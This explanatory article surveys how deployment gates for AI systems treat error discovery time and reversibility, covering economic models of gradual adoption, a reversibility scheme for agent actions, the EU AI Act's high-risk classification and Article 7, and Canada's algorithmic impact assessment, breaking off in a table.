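# Regulatory gates on AI deployment by domain and reversibility

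## What a deployment gate is and what reversibility means

A deployment gate is a condition that someone must meet before an AI system may be used, or used more widely. Some gates are set by law. In many countries, for example, a manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before hospitals may use its diagnostic software. Others are company policy, such as a list of safeguards that a new model needs before release. A gate can also be a program setting that makes a coding assistant wait until a person presses a key. In each case, someone can refuse approval, and the system's use is restricted until they give it.

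Whoever decides whether a system can be deployed usually has to do so before seeing much of how it fails. Two things then matter a great deal. Time to surface is the time between an error and when someone able to act on it learns of it. Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo a deployment and its effects. The two vary separately, though they are easy to confuse because both concern what happens after a mistake.

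### The four main kinds of gate

The narrowest permission is usually for a trial, in which a regulator lets a developer test a product for a limited time, often on a limited number of people. Some regulators do this through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which a firm develops or tests a new product under terms agreed with the regulator. EU law also provides for real-world testing, a temporary trial of an AI system on real people or in real settings before it goes on the market. Permission for a trial expires automatically, so the developer has to request further permission to continue.

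Authorisation by a sector regulator lasts longer. The bodies that oversee medical devices, vehicles, aircraft or financial markets allow a product into use for a stated purpose, and it generally stays in use until somebody acts to remove it. (The EU's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk classes, cuts across these sectors.)

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and other firms build it into their products, so nobody can list its uses before release. The decision to release it falls largely to the company that made it. The company may follow a frontier safety framework, which is its own published set of rules on which safeguards a model needs before the company develops it further, uses it internally or releases it.

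The last kind of gate works on one decision or action at a time. For example, a caseworker confirms a refusal before the letter goes out, or a user approves a command from an AI agent, a system that takes actions with software or other tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the classifying, and "in some way" covers more than approval beforehand, so the share of actions that a person approved one by one could be much lower.

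These gates differ most in how much a single approval permits. A person who approves a command risks only the harm that command can do, while a regulator who authorises a product exposes everyone who will encounter it. In an open-weight release, a company publishes a model's parameters so that anyone can run it, and that one decision permits every later use.

### How an error surfaces

Time to surface is the time between an AI system making an error and someone with the power to stop or correct the system learning of it. In between, someone has to notice that something has gone wrong and trace the problem to the AI system rather than to a clerk, a badly designed form or bad luck. The process can stall at any point. A hospital may notice a misread scan within a day but take months to work out that software misread it, or it may work this out quickly and never tell the manufacturer.

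Some invented numbers show why the length of the delay matters. Suppose a benefits office uses a system that decides 1,000 claims a day and wrongly refuses ten of them. If 90 days pass before someone able to act knows, 900 people have lost money they were owed. If the office then needs another 30 days to put human caseworkers back in charge, the number rises to 1,200. In general, a system that makes *n* decisions a day with error rate *e* leaves

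*n* × *e* × (*T* + *W*)

errors behind it, where *T* is the time to surface in days and *W* is the time it takes to stop using the system. The formula assumes a constant error rate and treats all errors as alike, which real ones are not. (How widely to deploy while *e* and *T* are still unknown is a harder problem, with its own formal models.) The formula also leaves open what happens to the 1,200 people, and that depends on how much of the damage the office can undo.

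### Withdrawal and repair

Reversibility combines withdrawal, which means stopping further use of a system, and repair, which means undoing or compensating for the effects it has already had. Bergen, a philosopher who examined whether a country can reverse the burial of its nuclear waste, makes the same distinction. He considers a technology reversible only if people can stop its further development and deployment and can also undo its undesirable outcomes. Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, includes both among sixteen conditions for trying out a new technology on society, alongside monitoring, gradual scaling and approval by a democratically legitimate body. He places the ability to stop under the duty to avoid harm. He places reversing harm, or compensating for it where reversal is impossible, under justice, a separate obligation that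 someone can fail while meeting the first.

Withdrawing an AI system is different from repairing the harm it has caused. A manufacturer may be able to switch off the driving software in a whole fleet of cars within minutes, but that doesn't undo the injuries of a pedestrian whom one of the cars has already hit. Once a company has released an open-weight model, nobody can contain it, as CFG's think-tank report *Beyond the binary* points out, and other people can modify it to get round its safeguards. Some individual harms can still be repaired, for example when a bank refunds the victim of a fraud committed with the model.

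Withdrawal also tends to get harder with time. In a nuclear waste repository, operators can retrieve the packages fairly easily at first. Retrieval gets harder once they seal the packages in place and backfill the tunnels, and final closure ends any realistic chance of it. Bergen attributes this kind of lock-in to many small commitments that are each hard to undo, including regulations and habits of thought as well as concrete. The same can happen to a benefits office that has let its caseworkers go. It can turn the software off at any time, but nobody would be left to decide claims, so having an off switch doesn't ensure that withdrawal is practical.

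Repair comes in degrees, and the most detailed attempt to grade it for AI agents comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*. Their scheme sorts an agent's actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule:

- An action with no outside effect, such as reading a file: the agent may go ahead.
- An action whose earlier state someone can restore exactly: the agent may act and then notify.
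- An action that someone can make good at a bounded, knowable cost: the agent asks, or draws on a budget approved in advance.
- An action that takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort to recover from: the agent asks every time.
- An irreversible action: the agent never acts on its own.

Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write that state back without another person's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change, and many changes fail this requirement. *Revisable by Design (2026)*, a theoretical paper on agents, separates an agent's own context, which an operator can always roll back, from its effects on the world, which an operator can roll back only in part. For example, if an agent has emailed a customer, a reset removes the email from the agent's context, but the customer still has it.

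Delay also makes repair harder. In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A more careful method, which removed only the agent's edit, kept the later work in all four, but it made no change when both edits fell on the same line. The files were small and artificial, but the difficulty is general, because legitimate work accumulates on top of an error while it stays hidden. Some repairs also have a deadline. If a service keeps deleted files for thirty days, a user who notices a mistaken deletion on day forty can no longer recover the file.

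It is hard to say how many actions are irreversible in practice. Anthropic classed 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample, or roughly 8,000, as irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as its example. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where earlier versions are often easy to recover, so the figure may not apply to other work. People also disagree about which actions count as irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* reports that one of its two authors rated 148 tools with the help of AI suggestions. Those ratings matched the paper's draft list for only 75 tools and put 67 in a more severe class. Part of the disagreement was over whether an outsider might have seen the change.

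### Four uses compared

The table places four uses on both measures. The entries describe typical cases, and the times are rough orders of magnitude.

| Use | Who notices first | Time to surface | Withdrawal | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code checked by automatic tests | The test program, then the developer | Seconds to minutes, if a test covers the error | Immediate | Full, until the code reaches users or others build on it |
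| Stock order | The trading firm's monitoring software or its trader | Seconds to hours | Seconds, for a firm that can halt the system and cancel open orders | Partial: the firm can trade back, but usually bears the loss |
| Driving decision | People in or near the car | At once for a crash; a near miss may never surface | Minutes to days | Money can replace a car; it cannot undo a serious injury or a death |
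| Wrongly refused benefit | The claimant, who may not know that it is an error | Weeks to years | Fast only if caseworkers can take over | Back payment is possible; undoing an eviction or an illness often is not |

Driving and benefits decisions are almost opposites in how quickly errors are discovered and whether they can be reversed. A crash is discovered at once, which protects later passengers but doesn't undo the harm to the current one. The benefits office can pay back a wrongly refused benefit in full, but perhaps years late. Judged only by speed of discovery, driving would be the safer use, while judged only by whether money can repair the harm, the benefits system would be, and neither ranking seems right.

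The claimant is also the first to notice the error and is badly placed to do anything about it. A refusal letter doesn't have to mention software, and someone who appeals it can't know that a thousand other people received the same letter. With tested code, noticing an error, tracing it and telling the right person happen almost at once, because the developer who sees the failed test is the one who can fix it. That may be part of why software engineers were the first to use agents at scale. But tests catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for. A security flaw that passes every test may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, after the code has been released to other people.

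### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter the car's design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, change had become very hard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers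 dealing with general-purpose AI. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights (2025)* notes that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake and undo its harm quickly and at little expense. This definition covers both how soon a mistake surfaces and how easily it can be repaired.

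Croy objects that the advice is hard to follow when it should help most. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and in 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution or the damage it would do. Without predicting how bad the mistakes will be, nobody can tell how much to spend on making them easier to correct. Collingridge's answer was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. He looked for warning signs such as long lead times, large units and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

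Croy's argument is stronger for harms that nobody has imagined, but much of the information a gate requires is more ordinary. Although a benefits office cannot know before launch how often its system will be wrong, it can know whether it records which decisions the system made, whether claimants can appeal, and whether it has kept enough staff to take over.

Experience since 1980 has also shown that the dilemma is less severe in some cases. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of managing such risks, finds that regulators did comparatively well where a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new process emits a known pollutant. They also did well where operators could build precaution into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation. They struggled with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities, a description that fits a general-purpose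 model much better than an automatic brake. Even in the easier cases, regulation often arrived late and then caught up. The article counts that as success only where natural systems can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

### Three questions for any gate

Anyone who designs or judges a gate can ask three questions. Must the decision-maker find out how soon errors will surface? Must they find out how far withdrawal and repair are possible? Do the answers affect the decision, whether by leading to fewer users, a shorter trial, a required human signature or a refusal?

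The third question is easy to overlook, because a rule can mention reversibility without using it. For example, the scheme by Waghmare and Sufi assigns a different treatment to each of its five classes, but the software they tested has only two outcomes at its default settings. It requests approval for the three upper classes and leaves existing permissions in force for the two lower ones. An action that someone can put right for a small, known sum therefore produces the same approval request as one that nobody can undo. Unless an administrator configures the software to refuse irreversible actions outright, the difference between the two has no effect on what the agent may do once a person approves. The five classes also don't depend on how soon anyone would notice a mistake.

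## How much to deploy before the harms are known

Before launch, a regulator usually knows neither how often a system will make errors nor how long those errors will take to surface, but must still decide how widely it can be deployed. Economists began to model this choice for AI in 2023, after an open letter called on laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Their answers range from decades of gradual adoption to immediate release, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether people learn about harms by waiting or only by using the technology, and whether people can stop using it once they know.

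### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes the case for slow adoption. It models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous, in which case a "disaster" strikes at some unknown date, and from then on the technology does more damage than good wherever people use it. Some sectors can then switch back and others can't. In the paper's example, secondary schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after it was clear that students were learning less.

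Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. This learning goes at the same speed whether one sector has adopted the technology or all of them have. A planner acting for society as a whole lets a sector switch once

*G* > *µ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

where *G* is the sector's immediate gain from switching, *µ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, *η* is the probability that the sector cannot switch back, and *L* is its total future loss if it cannot.

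The argument for delay depends entirely on *η*. If every sector could switch back, the right-hand side would be zero, and each would adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. This result also assumes that everyone recognises the disaster the moment it strikes, because a sector that switches back immediately suffers no damage in this model. A harm that stayed hidden for a few years would give even reversible sectors a reason to wait.

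As *µ* falls, the sectors with the least potential damage switch first and the others follow. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to go back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. Under the formula, only about 3% of sectors use the new technology after 20 years.

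If the growth advantage is 1.8 points, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The counterintuitive result that a better technology spreads more slowly depends on assuming that damage grows in proportion to the technology's quality. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold damage fixed instead, faster growth speeds up adoption. They think proportional damage fits AI better, since a more capable system also produces more effective disinformation. It fits some other harms less well, such as a wrongly refused benefit, which harms the claimant just as much however capable the software is.

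In this model, private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, since disinformation, for example, can be profitable for a social media platform while it harms everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on use could correct both problems. The tax would be higher in sectors that are less likely to be able to switch back, but a regulator would need detailed knowledge of each sector to set it. A cruder policy bars the sectors with the greatest potential damage from adopting until a fixed date and leaves the others free to choose. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although it is closer to a temporary ban than to a supervised trial. They prove that some version of it improves on no regulation.

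### Learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption mostly for simplicity. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that a harm can surface only if people use the technology, so a regulator can't learn about it by waiting. He gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short test but changes how people behave once it is in wide use.

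His model has two periods. In each one, a planner chooses the share of possible users who adopt the technology, from zero to one. Adoption by everyone brings a benefit *b* per period. If the technology is harmful, it also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*, so nobody would knowingly use a harmful technology. The planner starts with a probability *µ* that it is harmful and values the second period at *δ* times the first. If the technology is harmful, the chance that anyone finds out in the first period equals the share *x* who adopted it. When no harm surfaces, the planner's estimate falls to

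*µ*(1 − *x*) / [*µ*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *µ*)]

which Gans describes as an assumption that "no news is good news".

Suppose first that the planner can withdraw the technology after bad news. Adoption by everyone in the first period is then worth

*b* − *µd* + *δ*(1 − *µ*)*b*

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The third is the benefit of the second period, which arrives only if the technology is safe, because full use in the first period would have exposed any harm. The total is positive when *µ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*), and the planner should then let everyone adopt. Above that threshold, nobody should adopt. A partial rollout is never best here, because the chance of learning rises only in proportion to the number of people at risk.

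Now suppose that adoption is irreversible, perhaps because organisations have come to depend on the technology. The planner can add users in the second period but cannot remove any. Harm found in the first period then continues into the second, so it can be worth keeping some people out until the first results are in. Where a partial rollout is best, the share to admit is

*x* = [*b* − *µd* + *δµ*(*d* − *b*)] / [2*δµ*(*d* − *b*)]

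### A worked example

The following figures are invented to show how the model behaves. The table gives the best share of users to admit in the first period when the benefit is 1, the damage is 3 and the discount factor *δ* is 0.9.

| Chance of harm | If nobody can learn anything | If use reveals harm and is reversible | If use reveals harm and is irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
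| 30% | Everyone | Everyone | 59% |
| 36% | Nobody | Everyone | 44% |
| 45% | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |
| 50% | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

At a 45% chance of harm, full adoption has an expected result of 1 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.35 in the first period. But the technology has a 55% chance of being safe, and a safe second period is worth 0.9, which adds 0.495 on average. The total is +0.145, so finding out whether the technology is safe is worth the expected loss in the first period. If adoption is irreversible, the second period carries the same risk as the first. Full adoption then has an expected total of −0.665, and no smaller share has an expected total above zero.

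At 30%, adoption in the first period is worthwhile even apart from what it teaches, so reversibility affects only how many users should adopt. Everyone should adopt the technology if the planner can withdraw it later. If the planner can't, the best share is 59%, which is worth 0.28 compared with 0.19 for full adoption, because the other 41% avoid the damage if the technology turns out to be harmful. At 36%, the planner expects the technology to do more harm than good on average, but still lets 44% of users adopt it irreversibly, solely to learn whether the rest should follow.

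In these figures, the threshold for reversible adoption is 48.7%, compared with 33.3% when no learning is possible. Irreversible adoption should be full up to 20.8% and partial from there to about 37.5%, at which point the best share drops from about 41% to zero.

The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper gives different formulas for some of these results. It has a minus sign in the denominator of the reversible threshold, which would allow full adoption up to a 90% chance of harm, but the last line of its proof leads to a plus sign. The draft's formula for the partial share also contains an error. Its upper limit for irreversible adoption, 42.4% in this example, is too high because it is based on whether the planner would still add users after good news, not on whether the whole plan is better than staying out. At 40%, the plan loses about 0.09. These differences do not change the direction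 of the argument, and the article Gans published in 2025 again concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, more so when adoption is reversible.

"Reversible" in this model refers only to withdrawal. Repair would reduce the damage, *d*. If compensation or correction cut *d* from 3 to 2, the reversible threshold would rise from 49% to 66%. Gans compares spending on repair to insurance and points out that it partly replaces learning. Discovering a harm early is less valuable when the harm costs less to repair.

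### When harms surface slowly

Gans assumes that full adoption is certain to expose a harm by the end of the first period. For a wrongly refused benefit, which may take years to come to light, this is much too optimistic. The model is easy to extend, though the extension is not in his paper. Let *s* be the probability that a real harm surfaces in the first period when everyone uses the technology. Full reversible adoption is then worth

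*b* − *µd* + *δ*[(1 − *µ*)*b* − *µ*(1 − *s*)(*d* − *b*)]

if the planner carries on whenever no harm has appeared. At a 45% chance of harm, this comes to 0.145 − 0.81 × (1 − *s*), which is positive only if *s* is at least about 82%. If a real harm has an even chance of surfacing, full adoption loses 0.26. The planner could still withdraw the technology at any time, but would often not know that there was a reason to.

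A period in the model is the time until the planner next decides, so the timing of a review matters as much as the speed of the harm. If most appeals in a benefits system take a year, a regulator who reviews the system after six months makes *s* low by choosing that date.

Testing beforehand is an alternative to early release. Gans calls this "lab learning" and thinks it works best where the test resembles real use, as with drugs and building materials. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. In the 45% example, holding the technology back for a period to test it is better than immediate full adoption if the test has more than about a 57% chance of exposing a real harm. Early release therefore makes sense in this example only if use would expose a harm quickly and no good test is available.

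### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Regulators can learn about a technology's harms both as its scale increases and as time passes, but they rarely choose the scale themselves. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both facts. In the model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it cannot reduce the scale later. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but gives too little weight to harm or too much to its own gains.

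The proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how widely it would deploy the technology in the current period if it were in charge, using only what it knows, and sets that as the maximum. The firm may deploy less without penalty, but not more. For example, a regulator might allow 1,000 users in the first three months, then raise the limit to 10,000 if few problems appear or keep it at 1,000 if the reports are worrying.

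The rule guarantees that society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the scale directly, whatever the firm knows and however little it cares about harm. No other rule can guarantee more. The main idea of the proof is that a firm staying below the limit has a reason, such as private bad news or a wish to keep its options open. Since the firm takes harm less seriously than society does, a reason strong enough to hold the firm back is good enough for society too.

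If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive limit is also the only robust rule that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would clearly serve it better than the one it announced. A threat to ban a technology for good often fails this test, because the regulator may prefer to relent once the firm has expanded, and the firm can count on that. An adaptive limit remains the best rule when Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for safeguards that take time to build.

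These guarantees depend on the firm being the less cautious party. If a company holds back a useful product because it fears bad publicity, a speed limit doesn't help. The model also leaves out withdrawal, so the worst news can only freeze the technology at its current scale. Gans's results suggest that the limit could rise faster where withdrawal is easy. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

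Looking back from June 2026, they also judge that the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. This again infers safety from the absence of observed harm. The inference is strong for harms that would have surfaced within three years, but weak for harms that take longer or that nobody would trace to AI.

### Making firms pay afterwards

A different approach is to let firms decide for themselves and make them pay for any damage. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares this kind of liability with three other policies: a tax on a harmful technology, a ban on using it and a ban on research into it. In the paper's model, two technologies compete, and either might prove harmful. Gans finds that liability does at least as well as the tax, the tax does at least as well as the ban on use, and the ban on research does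 worst.

Liability outperforms regulation because it covers harms that nobody has yet proved. Gans assumes that a regulator will tax or ban a technology only on evidence of harm, because acting on suspicion is politically difficult. When one technology proves harmful, a ban therefore pushes users towards its rival, which may be just as harmful even though nobody has proved it yet. A firm that expects to pay for damage has to consider the rival's risks too. Bans also prevent research that might improve a harmful technology until its benefits exceed its costs.

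This result favors liability only over a regulator that cannot require a test or limit a release while the evidence is still coming in, and most deployment gates do those things. The ranking also depends on the size of the harm. Gans mainly studies damage that outweighs the benefits of an early version but not those of an improved one. If the damage would outweigh even the improved version's benefits, he accepts that the case for prohibition is stronger.

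Liability can fail to deter a firm from releasing a dangerous product. Suppose a firm expects to earn €1 million from a product that has a 5% chance of causing €100 million of damage. The expected damage is €5 million, so a firm that had to pay all of it would not release the product. But if the firm owns only €10 million, it can never pay more than that, so its expected liability is €500,000 and releasing the product becomes profitable. A firm with enough money to pay in full would also expect to pay only €500,000 if it wrongly believed that the risk was 0.5%, or if victims could trace only one case in ten back to the product.

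Gans allows for the first problem by capping what firms pay, and his ranking still holds, though firms then adopt some technologies too readily. He does not allow for firms that misjudge the risk, and he assumes that any harm has come to light by the end. But claimants who never learn that they were wrongly refused will not sue. Liability therefore depends on errors coming to light, as early deployment does, and if a harm is slow to appear, the firm may no longer exist when people sue.

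### Testing first, then approving

One response is to combine liability with compulsory testing. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone. When tests were cheap, compulsory testing with liability came close to the best possible outcome, even if developers could not pay for all the damage.

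By May 2026, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) had revised their paper, changing their recommendation and putting more weight on disagreement about risk. If developers and the regulator share the same beliefs, and developers can pay damages in full, liability alone produces the right decisions. If developers are more optimistic than the regulator, they expect to pay less in damages than they should and release too much. A tax set in advance could correct for this only if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was, but developers would have a reason to pretend to be worried to lower their tax.

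Guerreiro and colleagues now favour a two-stage policy that does not use liability. The regulator first either allows full release or requires a beta test, a release to a limited number of users. After the test, it approves the system for general use or orders its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will always want to sell as many copies as the limit allows. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real case of a developer limiting a release to learn about risks.

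However, the paper measures success by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right about the risk and the regulator is wrong, the policy enforces the regulator's mistake, and the paper counts the result as optimal.

The best size for a test depends on how quickly extra users add information. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a small trial reveals little. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the first users reveal the most. With one plausible setting, a test with a quarter of the users needed to guarantee an answer has a 50% chance of producing one. The best test is larger when the information is more valuable and smaller when each tester adds more expected harm. Without regulation, a developer would run too large a test because the developer ignores most of the harm to other people.

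*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), an opinion article, recommends small-scale experiments rather than a pause. Gans's formal model gives little support for keeping those experiments small, but a different learning curve would. In the 45% example, a trial on a tenth of users has an expected loss of 0.035, and it beats full adoption if it has more than about a 61% chance of exposing a real harm. A trial could plausibly reach that threshold for errors that are common and easy to see, such as misread scans that a second doctor checks. It could not reach it for a failure that appears once in a million uses, or for effects that arise only when nearly everyone has the technology.

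None of these tests helps much if the test release is irreversible. Guerreiro and colleagues model that case by giving the future no weight, so information from a test has no value and the regulator permits or forbids the release according to its expected effects. In Gans's model, partial release is still useful because some people can stay out until the results arrive. The right treatment depends on whether anyone can limit the release to part of the population. A health service can install software in 59% of its hospitals and wait for results before installing it in the rest, but a company that publishes an open-weight model can't limit who gets it.

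## Rating a use by domain and by reversibility

The economic models treat the size of the possible damage, and the chance that nobody can withdraw the technology, as known numbers. A regulator writing a general rule doesn't have these numbers for each system, so most rules sort uses into classes and attach duties to each class. The European Union sorts them mainly by lists of products and fields of use, while Canada's federal government scores each project with a questionnaire. Both schemes mention reversibility, but it has little effect on a system's class.

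### How a system becomes high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some practices and sets its strictest remaining requirements for high-risk AI systems. The provider, which develops and supplies the system, must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or what people use it for.

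The product route runs through Annex I, a list of existing EU safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if one of these laws requires an outside body to assess a product before sale, and the system is that product or a safety component of it. Section A of the annex includes the laws on medical devices, lifts and toys, and Section B includes those on cars, aircraft and trains. For Section B products, the AI Act's own duties mostly don't apply directly, and the EU will write equivalent requirements into each sector's laws.

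In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the product route. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance has no safety function unless its failure would endanger people. The amendment also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so machinery law will govern a factory robot's AI.

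The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The annex lists particular uses within each area. Under essential services, for example, it includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and systems that rate a person's creditworthiness.

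Of the four uses compared at the start, the benefits decision is therefore high-risk under Annex III, and driving software can be high-risk under Section B of Annex I. Neither list includes a program that places stock orders or a coding assistant in ordinary use. Whether a use is listed doesn't depend on how quickly someone would notice an error or whether anyone could correct it, so the trading program is outside the high-risk class even if nobody can reverse its errors. A benefits system remains high-risk even if the office repays every wrong refusal within a week.

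Reversibility also varies within a single area. Annex III lists both software that filters job applications and software that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour under employment, and both carry the same duties. An applicant wrongly rejected by the software has usually lost the job for good once someone else fills it, whereas a manager can correct a bad allocation of tasks the next day.

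An advantage of lists is that a provider can usually tell from the intended use which class its system belongs to, long before anyone knows how it will fail. A test based on reversibility would require the provider to forecast whether harm could be undone, and the provider would have a reason to be optimistic.

High-risk systems usually don't need a regulator's approval before launch. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body. For the other uses, the provider checks its own compliance and registers the system, and the authorities can intervene later.

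### Exemptions for minor tasks

Some software in a listed area does little more than clerical work. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it gives four conditions, any one of which is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
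- It looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make, for example by translating a document.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, can't use the exemption.

All four conditions concern how much the system influences a decision, not what happens if it makes an error. A system with little influence usually does little harm, because the person who makes the real decision can catch its mistakes. But if a document sorter files a claimant's medical certificate under the wrong name and the claimant misses a deadline as a result, the loss may be permanent, even though the sorter performed only a narrow procedural task.

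The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. Since the July 2026 amendment, the database entry no longer has to include a summary of why the provider considers the system exempt. Outsiders can still see that a provider has used an exemption, but a weak justification is now harder to spot.

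### The reversibility criterion in Article 7

The EU AI Act contains an explicit reversibility test, but it applies to changes in Annex III, the Act's list of uses. *Article 7* lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, add or modify uses if they fall within the list's eight existing areas and pose a risk at least equal to that of uses already listed. The Commission can't add a new area, so bringing stock trading into Annex III would take new legislation. A change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of member states objects within three months, which either can extend by another three.

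The Commission must consider eleven criteria when judging the risk. Point (i) is the extent to which an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available. Under the same point, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

This qualification takes away most of the criterion's effect. The Commission can add a use only if it poses a risk of harm to health and safety or an adverse impact on fundamental rights, and point (i) rules out treating any such harm as easily reversible. If an office refuses a benefit in breach of someone's rights and pays it a week later, neither that harm nor a wrongful deportation counts as easily reversible. The wording leaves some room to distinguish harms that are difficult to undo from those that are impossible to undo, but it provides no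 scale for doing so.

There is a reasonable case for the qualification. Paying a claimant months late doesn't undo the months they went without the money. Without the qualification, a company could argue that its system isn't high-risk because customers can always appeal. The drawback is that the Commission can't give weight to the difference between a use whose errors can be repaired quickly and completely and one whose errors can't be repaired, and a provider can't get its type of system off the list by making errors easier to undo.

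Some of the other criteria also relate to repair and discovery. The Commission must consider whether a person can override the system, whether people can opt out of its outcome, and whether EU law already provides effective redress. Claims for damages, the remedy on which the liability models rely, don't count as redress for this purpose.

Under point (e), the Commission considers whether a use has already caused harm or raised significant concerns, for example in reports to national authorities. Such evidence builds up fastest for harms that people notice and trace to the system, so a use whose errors tend to stay hidden, such as deciding benefits, will look safer on this criterion than it is. None of the eleven criteria covers how long errors take to surface, though a Commission official could consider this when deciding how much weight to give a lack of complaints.

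Removing a use from Annex III is harder than adding one. The Commission must find, taking the same criteria into account, that the use no longer poses any significant risk, and that removing it wouldn't lower the overall level of protection. Article 7 doesn't let a provider ask for a lower rating because its system is easy to reverse, and the system's rating still depends on Article 6 and the annexes.

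Legislators came closer to considering how long harm lasts when they justified one recent ban. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems made to generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, along with systems that foreseeably do so and lack adequate safeguards. The legislators cited potentially lasting psychological harm and the ease of abuse at scale, but nobody applying the ban has to assess whether a particular victim's harm will last.

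### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The July 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The new dates depend on which annex applies and do not take into account whether a harm is reversible. Article 7 is in the same part of the Act, so its criteria also do not apply until December 2027. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 7 or the list in Annex III.

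A company that lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the new duties apply to it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruitment program that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk regime for years. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers (the bodies that use it) have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

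The rule may discourage companies from improving old systems. Fixing a serious flaw might require a redesign, and a significant redesign would make the system subject to the full set of duties. Leaving the flaw in place could be cheaper, at least until someone sues under another law.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada scores each system individually. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit or a permit. The department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using such a system.

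In the May 2026 version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points come from six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
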